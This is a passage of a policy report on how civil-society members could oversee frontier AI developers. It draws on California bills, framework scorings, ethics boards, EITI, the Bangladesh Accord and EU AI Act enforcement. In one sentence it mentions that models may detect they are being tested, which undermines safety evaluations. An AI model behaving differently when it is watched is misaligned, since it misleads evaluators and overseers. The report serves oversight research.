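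By January 2026 the bill included a state commission instead. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a consumer lawyers' group, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology lobby groups among the opponents. TechNet, one of the lobby groups, argued that the bill lacked clear incentives and would create uncertainty.

In the June draft, the governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners: two from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of civil society and a representative of workers. The Attorney General and the head of the state's accountancy board would have held the other two seats. The commission would have written standards for auditors to apply, so civil society would have had a direct say in what counted as safe enough.

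The signed bill no longer includes the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, shows that the Government Operations Agency must now write the criteria by January 2028. The agency must consult "as appropriate with any of" nine groups, one of which covers consumer, labour and civil-society organisations, so it could probably comply without consulting any NGOs. It must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but it does not have to invite civil society to them.

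Civil society could also take part through verification, since a non-profit or university with enough technical expertise can apply to become a verification organisation. It may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, and these must cover false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

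Developers don't have to use these organisations. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider that the model passed an audit under the new standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This is better for injured people than the 2025 version would have been, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

AB 1405 regulates the wider market for audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the responsible agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors also may not retaliate against their employees for whistleblowing.

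The final, signed version restricts auditors' employment less than an earlier draft, which barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed version forbids them to seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and apply for a job there days later, unless some other interest or relationship had already compromised the audit. The Global Network Initiative, a voluntary body, has the stricter rule.

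### Scoring the published frameworks

Researchers can do one kind of check without confidential access. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it is willing to accept.

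A company's score on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a company or campaigner can dispute individual scores.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12 scored would have reached 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the gap. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Six companies outside the 12 had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but had not published any, which anyone can verify without scoring.

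This kind of work is good at showing whether a promise is specific enough to check. It can also reveal when a company weakens its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had included specific limits on dangerous abilities in a draft framework and removed them from the final version. xAI's model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack abilities. Both documents were public, but someone had to compare them and look up the model's test results.

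The scores can't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company with careful staff and a short framework could score lower than one with an elaborate framework that everybody ignores. The method also gives credit for having a limit or hiring an auditor, even if the limit is far too high or the auditor isn't competent.

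The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third in their ranking. They disclosed this, but a body that published official scores would need a rule against scoring its own members' work.

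Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% was for a May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, the 12 frameworks came to little more than a hundred pages, so a few people could score them again after every revision. Civil-society members of a body could commission this work and publish all of it without a developer's permission or a secrecy agreement.

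## How lay participants can judge technical safety claims

Scoring a published framework takes patience more than training in AI. Judging the test results in a system card is harder, and most people civil society might send to a board have never run such a test. Their inexperience matters more if the board asks them to judge test results than if it asks them to score frameworks.

### Which questions need technical skill

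In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology. As a precaution, it treated the model as having reached the threshold anyway and switched on extra safeguards.

| Part of the passage | Needs technical skill | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive evidence | Could the tests have found the ability if the model had it? | Did OpenAI run every test it had promised? |
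| Help for a novice | Do good answers in a written test predict what a novice could do in a laboratory? | Is help for novices the right place to draw the line? |
| A precaution | Was the model close to the threshold or well below it? | Who made this decision, and who could overrule it? |
| Extra safeguards | How often can a determined user get round them? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |

To answer some of the non-technical questions, lay members need documents more than technical training. To check whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised, a lay member needs a list of those tests and a list of the ones it ran. If a developer claims to have consulted the public, a lay member can ask whom it consulted and what it changed as a result.

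*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with the practices of 130 people who build AI systems. The guidance recommended consultation as a way to share power and anticipate risks, but the companies mostly consulted people for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers. Most of the 130 came from a website that supplies paid survey participants, so the results may not describe frontier developers.

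A worked example can also teach lay members to ask what success rate a safety test could have missed, even if they need a specialist to interpret the answer. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would still have more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 50. A user who made 200 attempts with that model would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

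Acceptable risk is harder to separate from the technical questions. Suppose a lay panel accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model will cause a catastrophe. If specialists' estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the panel can't tell whether the model is within the limit. But the panel could set its limit before seeing any estimates, which would stop a developer from proposing a limit that its model happens to meet.

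Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, argue that people affected by AI have a right to help set such thresholds. They concede that the need for technical oversight may limit participation where the stakes are high, and that inviting people to take part without giving them power can become "participation-washing".

Technical members can also lack the expertise to judge some claims. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* is an interview study of a committee that considers which medicines should be available without a prescription. Its members wanted to hear from patients but thought the science too difficult for a patient representative. Yet one voting member complained of having "no idea what to vote for" when the committee considered drugs for snakes and fish. A machine-learning engineer on an AI board could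 have similar trouble with claims about pathogens.

### Non-scientists on research ethics boards

Lay people have served alongside scientists on research ethics boards for decades. These boards decide whether a study on human subjects may go ahead, and many countries require them to include at least one lay, non-scientific or community member. Members of a frontier AI board would do similar work, reading a technical plan and deciding whether its risks to other people are acceptable.

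*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on these boards and what they know. Most lay members concentrated on the consent form, which tells participants what will happen to them, and relied heavily on the scientists for everything else. Several studies reported that scientists dominated the discussions. In a British study, some members couldn't clearly say whether they were experts or lay.

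Sengupta and Lo (2003), in *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, studied 32 lay members of 11 institutional review boards (IRBs) at leading American medical institutions. Nearly all (94%) said their main contribution was to simplify consent forms. They also wanted more training, when they joined and afterwards, according to Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*.

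Lay members seem to have had a better experience at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed its boards and received replies from about 25 non-scientists. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that nearly three-quarters of them also considered the consent form their primary duty, but that they felt they contributed actively and that other members listened. Lay members at academic medical centres, by contrast, reported feeling ill prepared and not respected. Such feelings are probably avoidable, although the NIH survey was small and covered only one institution.

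Recordings of meetings are useful because people may misremember how much they contributed. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* uses recordings of 17 meetings. It found that community members were seldom the main reviewer of an application and hesitated to take that role, but paid more attention than others to confidentiality.

Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members or training makes a board most effective. It is therefore unclear from the studies whether lay members stop dangerous research or mainly improve the paperwork. On an AI board, lay members could easily end up editing the public summary of a system card while the engineers decided whether the tests were good enough. Their edits would help readers understand the summary, but its claims could still be misleading.

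One study in the review compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, who advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisers saw themselves as experts on their community. This suggests that an AI body could give its lay members specific jobs instead of asking them for "a lay view". For example, they could report whether the developer ran the promised tests and whether anyone overruled the safety staff.

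Having more lay members may also help. According to the National Academies, two American advisory bodies recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of each ethics board. On a board of twelve, a nervous public member would then have at least two others to back them up. But Relias Media reported that Sengupta thought a board's culture would change only if its scientists responded differently to lay members.

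### Patient and consumer representatives on drug committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, seeks advice from committees made up mostly of scientists. The law also requires a consumer representative, the agency has appointed a patient representative since 1991, and both can vote.

*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined who filled these seats at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

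The public often had no way of knowing this. Many representatives did not mention these organisations at the meeting, and the FDA has no system for telling the public who funds them. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form. The real figures may be higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug-company donors if they could not find any.

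They did not test whether these ties affected anyone's vote. There is also no good evidence on whether the representatives improve the committees' advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA mostly acted in line with its committees between 2010 and 2021, but did not measure the non-experts' influence separately. At least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so one representative could occasionally decide the result.

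A frontier AI body should ask candidates who funds their organisation as well as who pays them personally, because someone who owns no shares in a developer may still work for an NGO that would have to close without the developer's grants. The body should publish the answers and count grants from a developer's founders and large shareholders as well as from the company.

### Activists who learned trial design

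In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists tried to change how researchers tested new drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how these activists, most of whom had no scientific training, became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw the research.

AIDS activists often started with the written plan for a single clinical trial, then learned whatever they needed to understand it, such as how the virus copied itself or how agencies approved drugs. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he also said that Harrington became an important contributor.

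The activists knew that the rules for keeping trial data clean were making some of it false, a problem many researchers had overlooked. Researchers excluded people who had taken certain other drugs, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took them during the trial. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind, could not join a trial because he had already tried another treatment for the same condition. Patients with few other options lied to get into trials, or secretly took other medicines once they were in.

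In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, contrasted trials that reflect the untidiness of ordinary treatment with trials that use very similar patients to get a clear answer. Activists argued for the first approach and won support from some statisticians and ethicists. Researchers then accepted broader entry rules, more varied participants and the use of other medicines during trials.

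Civil-society members of an AI body could use existing disagreements in the same way. For example, specialists disagree about how far to trust a safety test if the model can detect that it is being tested. A representative would need to understand the specialists' arguments well enough to make a developer answer them, but wouldn't need to come up with new ones.

Other parts of the activists' success would be harder to repeat. More than a thousand people joined each of two protests, at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 and the NIH's in 1990. Researchers also needed patients to join the trials and follow the rules, which gave activists who could speak for patients bargaining power. An AI developer can test its models without help from civil society. Patients could also read the plan of a trial they were considering, whereas most developers' internal test plans never leave the company.

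The activists were also unusual. Most of the leaders were well-educated, middle-class white men from communities that included many doctors and scientists, and many of them or their friends were dying. Epstein says this is not the typical case in science. His history is good evidence that lay people can master a technical subject, but a body can't use it to predict how many of its representatives will.

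### Representatives in EITI's national groups

EITI's representatives have a more ordinary experience of technical work. MSI Integrity's *Protecting the Cornerstone* (2015) reviewed the rules of the national groups in 29 of the 41 countries then in EITI. The other twelve had not made their rules accessible and didn't supply them on request. The researchers also studied how groups worked in practice in 15 countries, visited five of them, and interviewed more than 80 people. Publish What You Pay, a civil-society coalition, requested the study but did not control it.

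In at least seven of the 15 groups, the government was involved in choosing civil society's representatives in a way that threatened their independence. In Cameroon, people the government had picked in 2007 were still members years later, despite complaints from other organisations.

A third of the 15 groups did not reimburse travel, which made it hard for people from mining areas to attend meetings in the big cities. In Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, attendance payments could reach about $6,000 a year, more than three times the average income per person. Some representatives in Cameroon refused the money because they thought it created a conflict of interest.

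The representatives also too often neglected to work together before and after meetings, or to find out what the people they represented wanted. MSI Integrity found better practice in the Philippines, where civil society set its own criteria for independence and expertise and chose its representatives openly.

In its reply, *Right questions – but not necessarily the right answers*, EITI's secretariat welcomed the attention to how the groups were run but did not accept all the conclusions.

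The study did not test whether representatives understood the payment figures, but it suggests that training alone would not have been enough. Representatives who never meet can't divide a long technical report among themselves, and a representative whom the government selected may not want to find fault with it. Civil-society members of an AI body would face the same problems if the developers chose them or controlled their expenses.

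### What randomly chosen citizens can add

A board can also consult citizens chosen by lot. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first survey a random, representative sample. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. A second survey measures how their views have changed.

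*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants can only choose between options that somebody else has written. A developer that wrote the options could ask which safeguards people preferred without ever asking whether it should release the model.

Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll in Norway, with a control group, about the use of AI in public services. Participants considered using AI in decisions about where to settle refugees, how to help unemployed people into work, and whom to release on parole. After learning more about these uses, they were more supportive of AI overall. The experiment shows that information can change people's views, but greater support does not necessarily mean better judgement, since an overly optimistic briefing could have the same effect.

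In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions, even if that made it less accurate. Jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued an explanation at least as much for hiring and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, helped commission the juries and drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, a rare example of an authority using citizens' conclusions about AI.

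In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants supported letting chatbots use earlier conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Meta was not obliged to follow the results.

The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle, about disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants did not question experts or get a full briefing, so the exercise was closer to a poll than a jury.

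These exercises are decent evidence that ordinary people can weigh one value against another when they have time and information. But the organisers told the British jurors how accurate each imaginary system was, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the figure was true. Readers of a system card do have to decide that, because the developer supplies the figures and has an interest in how they look.

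Researchers could test whether lay participants can judge technical safety claims by giving citizens passages from system cards, some of them altered to hide a serious flaw, such as a test run on a version of the model that refused to answer. They would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose one passage in five is misleading, and a panel objects to 80% of the misleading passages and 70% of the honest ones. Only about 22% of its objections would be right, compared with 20% if it objected at random. Researchers could repeat the test with different kinds of help to see which improved the result most.

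### What support would help

No experiment has compared the main kinds of support for lay members of an AI board, but the experience of other bodies gives some idea of their value.

| Support | What it would let lay members do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A technical secretariat answerable to the civil-society bloc | Get a briefing on every report and ask basic questions in private | Costs the most, and may end up deciding what members think |
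| Paid time | Read the documents and attend every meeting | Large payments can make members afraid to lose the seat |
| Experts of their own choosing | Challenge a particular test | Few experts are independent of the developers |
| Plain-language summaries | Understand the developer's main claims | The writer decides what to leave out |
| Confidential access | Check the public version against the evidence | Members can't discuss what they read |

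The secretariat's independence matters as much as its skill. Of the national EITI groups that MSI Integrity assessed, 77% had their secretariat in a government office, and most members interviewed thought the secretariat was closely aligned with the government. In an AI body, the developers would probably offer to lend staff to the secretariat. Civil-society members should be able to hire and dismiss their own staff, with money from a fixed levy that developers can't reduce after an unfavourable report.

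A secretariat could also help lay members who are nervous about asking questions. *Patient and public involvement in randomised clinical trials* reports the experiences of members of the public on committees that run medical trials. One of them kept quiet for fear of asking something that was obvious to everyone else. A briefing before the meeting would let such a person ask basic questions, which experts sometimes forget to ask.

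California's utility regulator has a useful system for funding participants' time and outside experts. It can order a utility to pay a consumer group's costs, including its lawyers and expert witnesses, if the group made a substantial contribution to a decision. The utility pays for criticism of its proposals but does not choose the critics. However, the group gets the money only afterwards, and a small NGO might not be able to afford to start. An AI body could pay part of the cost in advance. It could also publish the rates to avoid the secrecy that MSI Integrity found in some EITI groups.

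Outside experts would be most useful on narrow questions, such as whether 50 attempts were enough. Tumilty and colleagues found that ethics boards benefited from outside expertise when they used it, but little is known about how often they did. Lay members may not realise when they need an expert, which is another reason to have permanent staff.

Plain-language summaries cost little to produce, and lay members have plenty of experience improving them through their work on consent forms. An AI body could ask several lay readers questions about a summary and send it back for revision if they misunderstood the risk. This would identify confusing language, but to find out whether a safety test was missing, someone working for the civil-society members would need confidential access. Some members of the Global Network Initiative's board already have such access to reports on technology companies.

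If a body could afford only one of these supports, a small secretariat would probably be the best choice. Its staff could recruit experts, check summaries and read confidential material. With only a summary, lay members would depend on whoever wrote it.

### Staying lay and staying in touch

Training may defeat the purpose of having lay members if they come to think like the experts. Epstein found some evidence of this among AIDS activists. As they learned more, several who had attacked strict trials came to favour them. Other activists accused them of losing touch with patients and being seduced by science. The movement divided into what one researcher called "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, and these tensions contributed to splits in several cities.

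A board can also fill a lay seat with someone who is not a layperson. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, explains why he joined an American ethics board as a member of the public. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years and had represented scientists on such boards for 25 of those years. He may well have been an excellent reviewer, but he could hardly tell the board how its plans looked to someone without scientific training.

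However, the activists may have changed their minds because strict trials were the best way to find out which drugs worked. By then the hope of a quick cure had faded, and patients needed reliable evidence. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the activists in any fundamental sense. A civil-society representative on an AI board would likewise be right to change their mind after learning that a test is better than it looked.

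Not every civil-society representative needs to be a layperson. An NGO can send an engineer to examine tests, as long as the engineer answers to the NGO. An outsider's view is more important for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a body could put that question to a new group of randomly chosen citizens each time. These citizens would lack experience, but they would need less of it than someone looking for flaws in a test.

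Confidentiality is a more difficult problem, because secrecy weakens the threat of replacement on which Ayres and Braithwaite relied to keep representatives honest.

American trade law offers a partial solution. In disputes over unfairly priced imports, a company's outside lawyers can see a rival's confidential figures if they promise not to show them to the company. They can still use the figures to argue its case. Civil society's experts could similarly read the results of a biological test and tell their representative on the body only whether the results supported the developer's claim. The representative could then discuss everything they knew with the organisations they represented.

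The experts could also publish a short verdict in agreed wording: the evidence supports the claim, does not support it, or is insufficient. None of these verdicts would help anyone make a weapon. But a developer with a veto would probably block unfavorable verdicts, so the body would have to settle the wording before anyone read the results.

Outsiders would still have to trust the experts. Two reviewers from rival organisations could read the same material and publish separate verdicts. If they disagreed, the public would know that something needed a closer look. If each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of being too friendly with the developer, both would be too friendly only 4% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because most qualified people in the field have worked for the same few companies.

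## What happens when a company does not comply, and whether disclosure changes conduct

If an independent reviewer finds that a developer's safety claim is false, a voluntary body can publicise the failure, suspend the member or expel it. It can also take the member to arbitration if the member has signed a contract that allows this. Publicity, suspension and expulsion matter to a company only as much as its reputation and membership do, and some bodies weaken these sanctions further by not listing the members they have disciplined, as MSI Integrity found.

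### Azerbaijan leaves the day after its suspension

Azerbaijan was the first country to join EITI, in 2003, and the first that EITI judged compliant, in 2009. In April 2015 it also became the first that EITI downgraded, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a non-profit that works on oil and mining policy. EITI downgraded it because of how the government treated civil society. JAMnews' *Azerbaijan’s membership in the prestigious international organization suspended* lists what EITI wanted: simpler registration of grants, an end to travel bans on activists, and access to their frozen bank accounts.

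A second review in October 2016 still found too little progress, and the board gave the government until March. In February, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2017), NGOs told board members that the government had not carried out the board's recommendations. The board suspended Azerbaijan on 9 March. EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017) gives only one reason, that the country had not fully met the corrective actions on civil society.

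The next day Azerbaijan announced that it was leaving EITI immediately. The State Oil Fund of Azerbaijan's *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan* (2017) called the suspension unfair, complained that EITI had moved far from its original subject, and promised that the country would keep disclosing its oil revenues.

The threat of suspension probably had some effect, since EITI acknowledged that the government had made progress on the corrective actions. EITI meant the suspension to be temporary, with a new review due to start that July. But once the board had imposed it, the board had little leverage left, and local activists lost a forum in which the government had to deal with them.

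Lenders could have made leaving expensive for Azerbaijan. bne IntelliNews reported that the country's departure put the financing of a major gas project at risk, but seven months later the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development lent $500 million towards one of the project's pipelines.

EITI's board does not always go as far as suspension. According to the minutes of its November 2023 meeting (EITI, 2023), civil-society members of a committee wanted to give Tajikistan a score that would have led to suspension, but accepted a higher one as a compromise, with a full review to follow in about six months. So when decisions require consensus, members may bargain over whether someone has broken the rules as well as over what the rules are.

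### Chevron leaves, and the board decides against sanctions

EITI also has about 60 "supporting companies", which help fund it and can sit on its board. It expects them to publish their taxes and other payments in every country where they work, including countries outside EITI. In September 2021 it published a spreadsheet showing which companies did so. The Star's *Exxon, Chevron conceal payments to some governments* (2021) reported that ExxonMobil and Chevron did not, although both had board seats.

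EITI's chair, Helen Clark, had said that a board committee would consider consequences for companies that fell short. The board took more than two years to settle the matter. In June 2023 it discussed recommendations from a second assessment but could not agree on them and passed them to a new committee.

On 28 September, Chevron wrote to Clark that it was leaving. According to EITI, the company wanted to focus on its environmental and social reporting and on the financial disclosures that the law requires where it operates. Clancy Moore and Matthieu Salomon, two civil-society members of the board, wrote for Publish What You Pay that avoiding scrutiny seemed a likely reason. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

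Two months later the board agreed not to sanction companies that failed to meet the expectations. It would publish each company's results and ask those that fell short to explain in writing how they planned to improve. Civil-society members were disappointed and complained that a company on the board was not fully meeting the expectations. The minutes don't name the company, though Moore and Salomon had already criticised ExxonMobil for keeping its seat while withholding payment details. Under the consensus rule, companies could have vetoed any sanction on themselves.

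The 2023 edition of the standard includes a milder penalty (EITI, 2023). It makes a company's assessment the primary consideration in choosing company board members and gives priority to candidates that fully meet the expectations, but the companies themselves choose the candidates.

Publicity may have had more effect. According to EITI, 44 of 62 companies published their payments in countries outside EITI in 2021, and 52 of 57 did by 2023. The two groups of companies were not identical, and some were about to face an American law requiring the same information, so the increase can't all be attributed to publicity. Publicity also had less effect on other expectations, since 73% of the companies still fell short on disclosing beneficial owners.

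This American law limited the damage from Chevron's departure. Chevron's *Form SD*, a filing with the SEC, explains that oil, gas and mining companies must disclose what they pay to governments. For 2023, Chevron (2023) reported $16.6 billion in payments, including $1.1 billion in a zone that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia share and $201 million in Thailand. None of those three countries belongs to EITI, so the payments there are the kind that Chevron had declined to publish in 2021.

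### The Bangladesh Accord goes to arbitration

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Bangladesh Accord, a five-year contract that eventually covered more than 200 brands. Each brand promised to require its supplier factories to fix fire and structural hazards, and to ensure that the factories could afford the repairs.

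Brands and unions each had three votes on the Accord's steering committee. Under the dispute clause, quoted in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2013), the committee decides a complaint by majority vote within 21 days. Either side can then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country can enforce the arbitrators' decision.

In 2016 two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, complained that two brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time. The committee could not agree on either complaint. According to the minutes, all three union representatives found merit in one of the complaints, but none of the three brand representatives did.

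The accused brands argued that the unions could not appeal because the committee had never made a decision. The arbitrators rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), finding it sufficient that the committee had investigated, failed to agree and told the parties so in writing. A tie therefore allowed the unions to go to arbitration, whereas on many boards it would have ended the complaint.

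Both brands settled before the main hearing. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that the second settlement provided $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory, and $300,000 for a union fund to support workers. In the year after the unions filed the case, one supplier had completed about half of its repairs at the start and more than 90% by the end, but many others stayed near half.

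These figures come from the winning side, and the factory that improved may not be typical. But the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) confirms that both brands had met their obligations under the settlements by June 2018, less than two years after the unions began the cases.

Arbitration was expensive. Each side paid an initial deposit of €75,000 per case, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), and the unions relied on a large law firm that worked for free. The arbitrators also kept the brands' names secret, which would not suit a body meant to make companies disclose information.

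An AI body could adopt an improved version of the Accord's dispute clause. Developers would agree in advance that a tied vote goes to arbitration, that the arbitrators can order them to publish a missing test result, and that the decision will name the developer. A fund that all members pay into could cover the complainant's costs. Getting developers to sign would be difficult. The brands signed after a disaster killed over a thousand people, and frontier developers have faced nothing comparable.

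### Why one departure matters more in frontier AI

If one of the Accord's 200 brands had refused to renew, the agreement would still have covered the others, and many of the departing brand's factories probably supplied brands that stayed. A frontier AI body with four members would lose much more if one left, because no other member could answer for that company's models, and the company most likely to leave may be the one with the most to hide.

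If disclosure slows releases, a company that leaves the body can launch sooner and take customers from the remaining members, which gives them a reason to leave too. A board that expects this will be reluctant to punish anyone.

A penalty that depends on the member's consent therefore can't exceed what membership is worth to that member. A developer that values membership at $50 million might pay a $30 million fine to stay, but it would leave rather than pay $80 million. FINRA can impose larger penalties because a broker it expels can't legally deal with the public.

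A law removes much of the advantage of leaving a disclosure body. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice and that X has signed only the safety chapter. Both companies still have to obey the AI Act if they sell general-purpose models in Europe. A fixed-term contract also helps, because a developer that signed for five years can't escape a complaint by resigning in the third year.

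### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion finds that its new model has failed a safety test. Disclosing the result would delay the launch and cost $200 million. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be caught and penalized if it withholds the result. These figures are invented, but the legal maximum penalties are real.

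California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

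| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| California, 20 violations | $20 million | $4 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| Expulsion from a voluntary body, if membership is worth $300 million | $300 million | $60 million | 67% |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million | 17% |

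California would need a penalty above $1 billion to deter this developer if the chance of being penalized were 20%. At the same chance, its current maximum of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000, which would be enough to deter a developer that could save $100,000 by not writing a transparency report.

The EU's maximum fine is only just large enough to deter the company in this example. With a 20% chance of being imposed, it outweighs a gain of up to 0.6% of annual turnover from not complying, or about two days' sales. A regulator may also impose a much smaller fine.

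Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone notices the omission, an 80% chance that officials can then prove it, and a 50% chance that they then decide to act. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of a penalty. If political pressure halves the chance that officials act, the expected fine falls to $120 million, making concealment profitable.

Regulators can face political pressure when they penalize companies. When the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

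A body with good auditors and civil-society members could make concealment riskier. If it raised the chance of detection from 50% to 75%, the expected EU fine would rise from $240 million to $360 million. The expected Californian penalty would rise from $200,000 to $300,000, which is too small an increase to matter to any large developer. Better detection would therefore deter concealment far more where the penalty is already large.

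The EU can also restrict access to a model, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If the developer in the example made a quarter of its sales in Europe, losing them for two months would cost about $1.7 billion, more than the maximum fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thought that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

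### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

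Another set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under the act by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

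California's SB 53 also seems to have led to no public case in its first eleven months. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking its disclosure rules. In November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force.

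Civil-society organisations wanted the EU to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an open letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". But an NGO has no formal way to start a case about a developer's safety disclosures. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security.

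Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. An NGO has neither option, so it would have to lobby the AI Office informally or persuade one of them to come forward. That leaves it much weaker than the public-interest group in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, which could go to court when the regulator did nothing.

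### Whether EITI changed conduct

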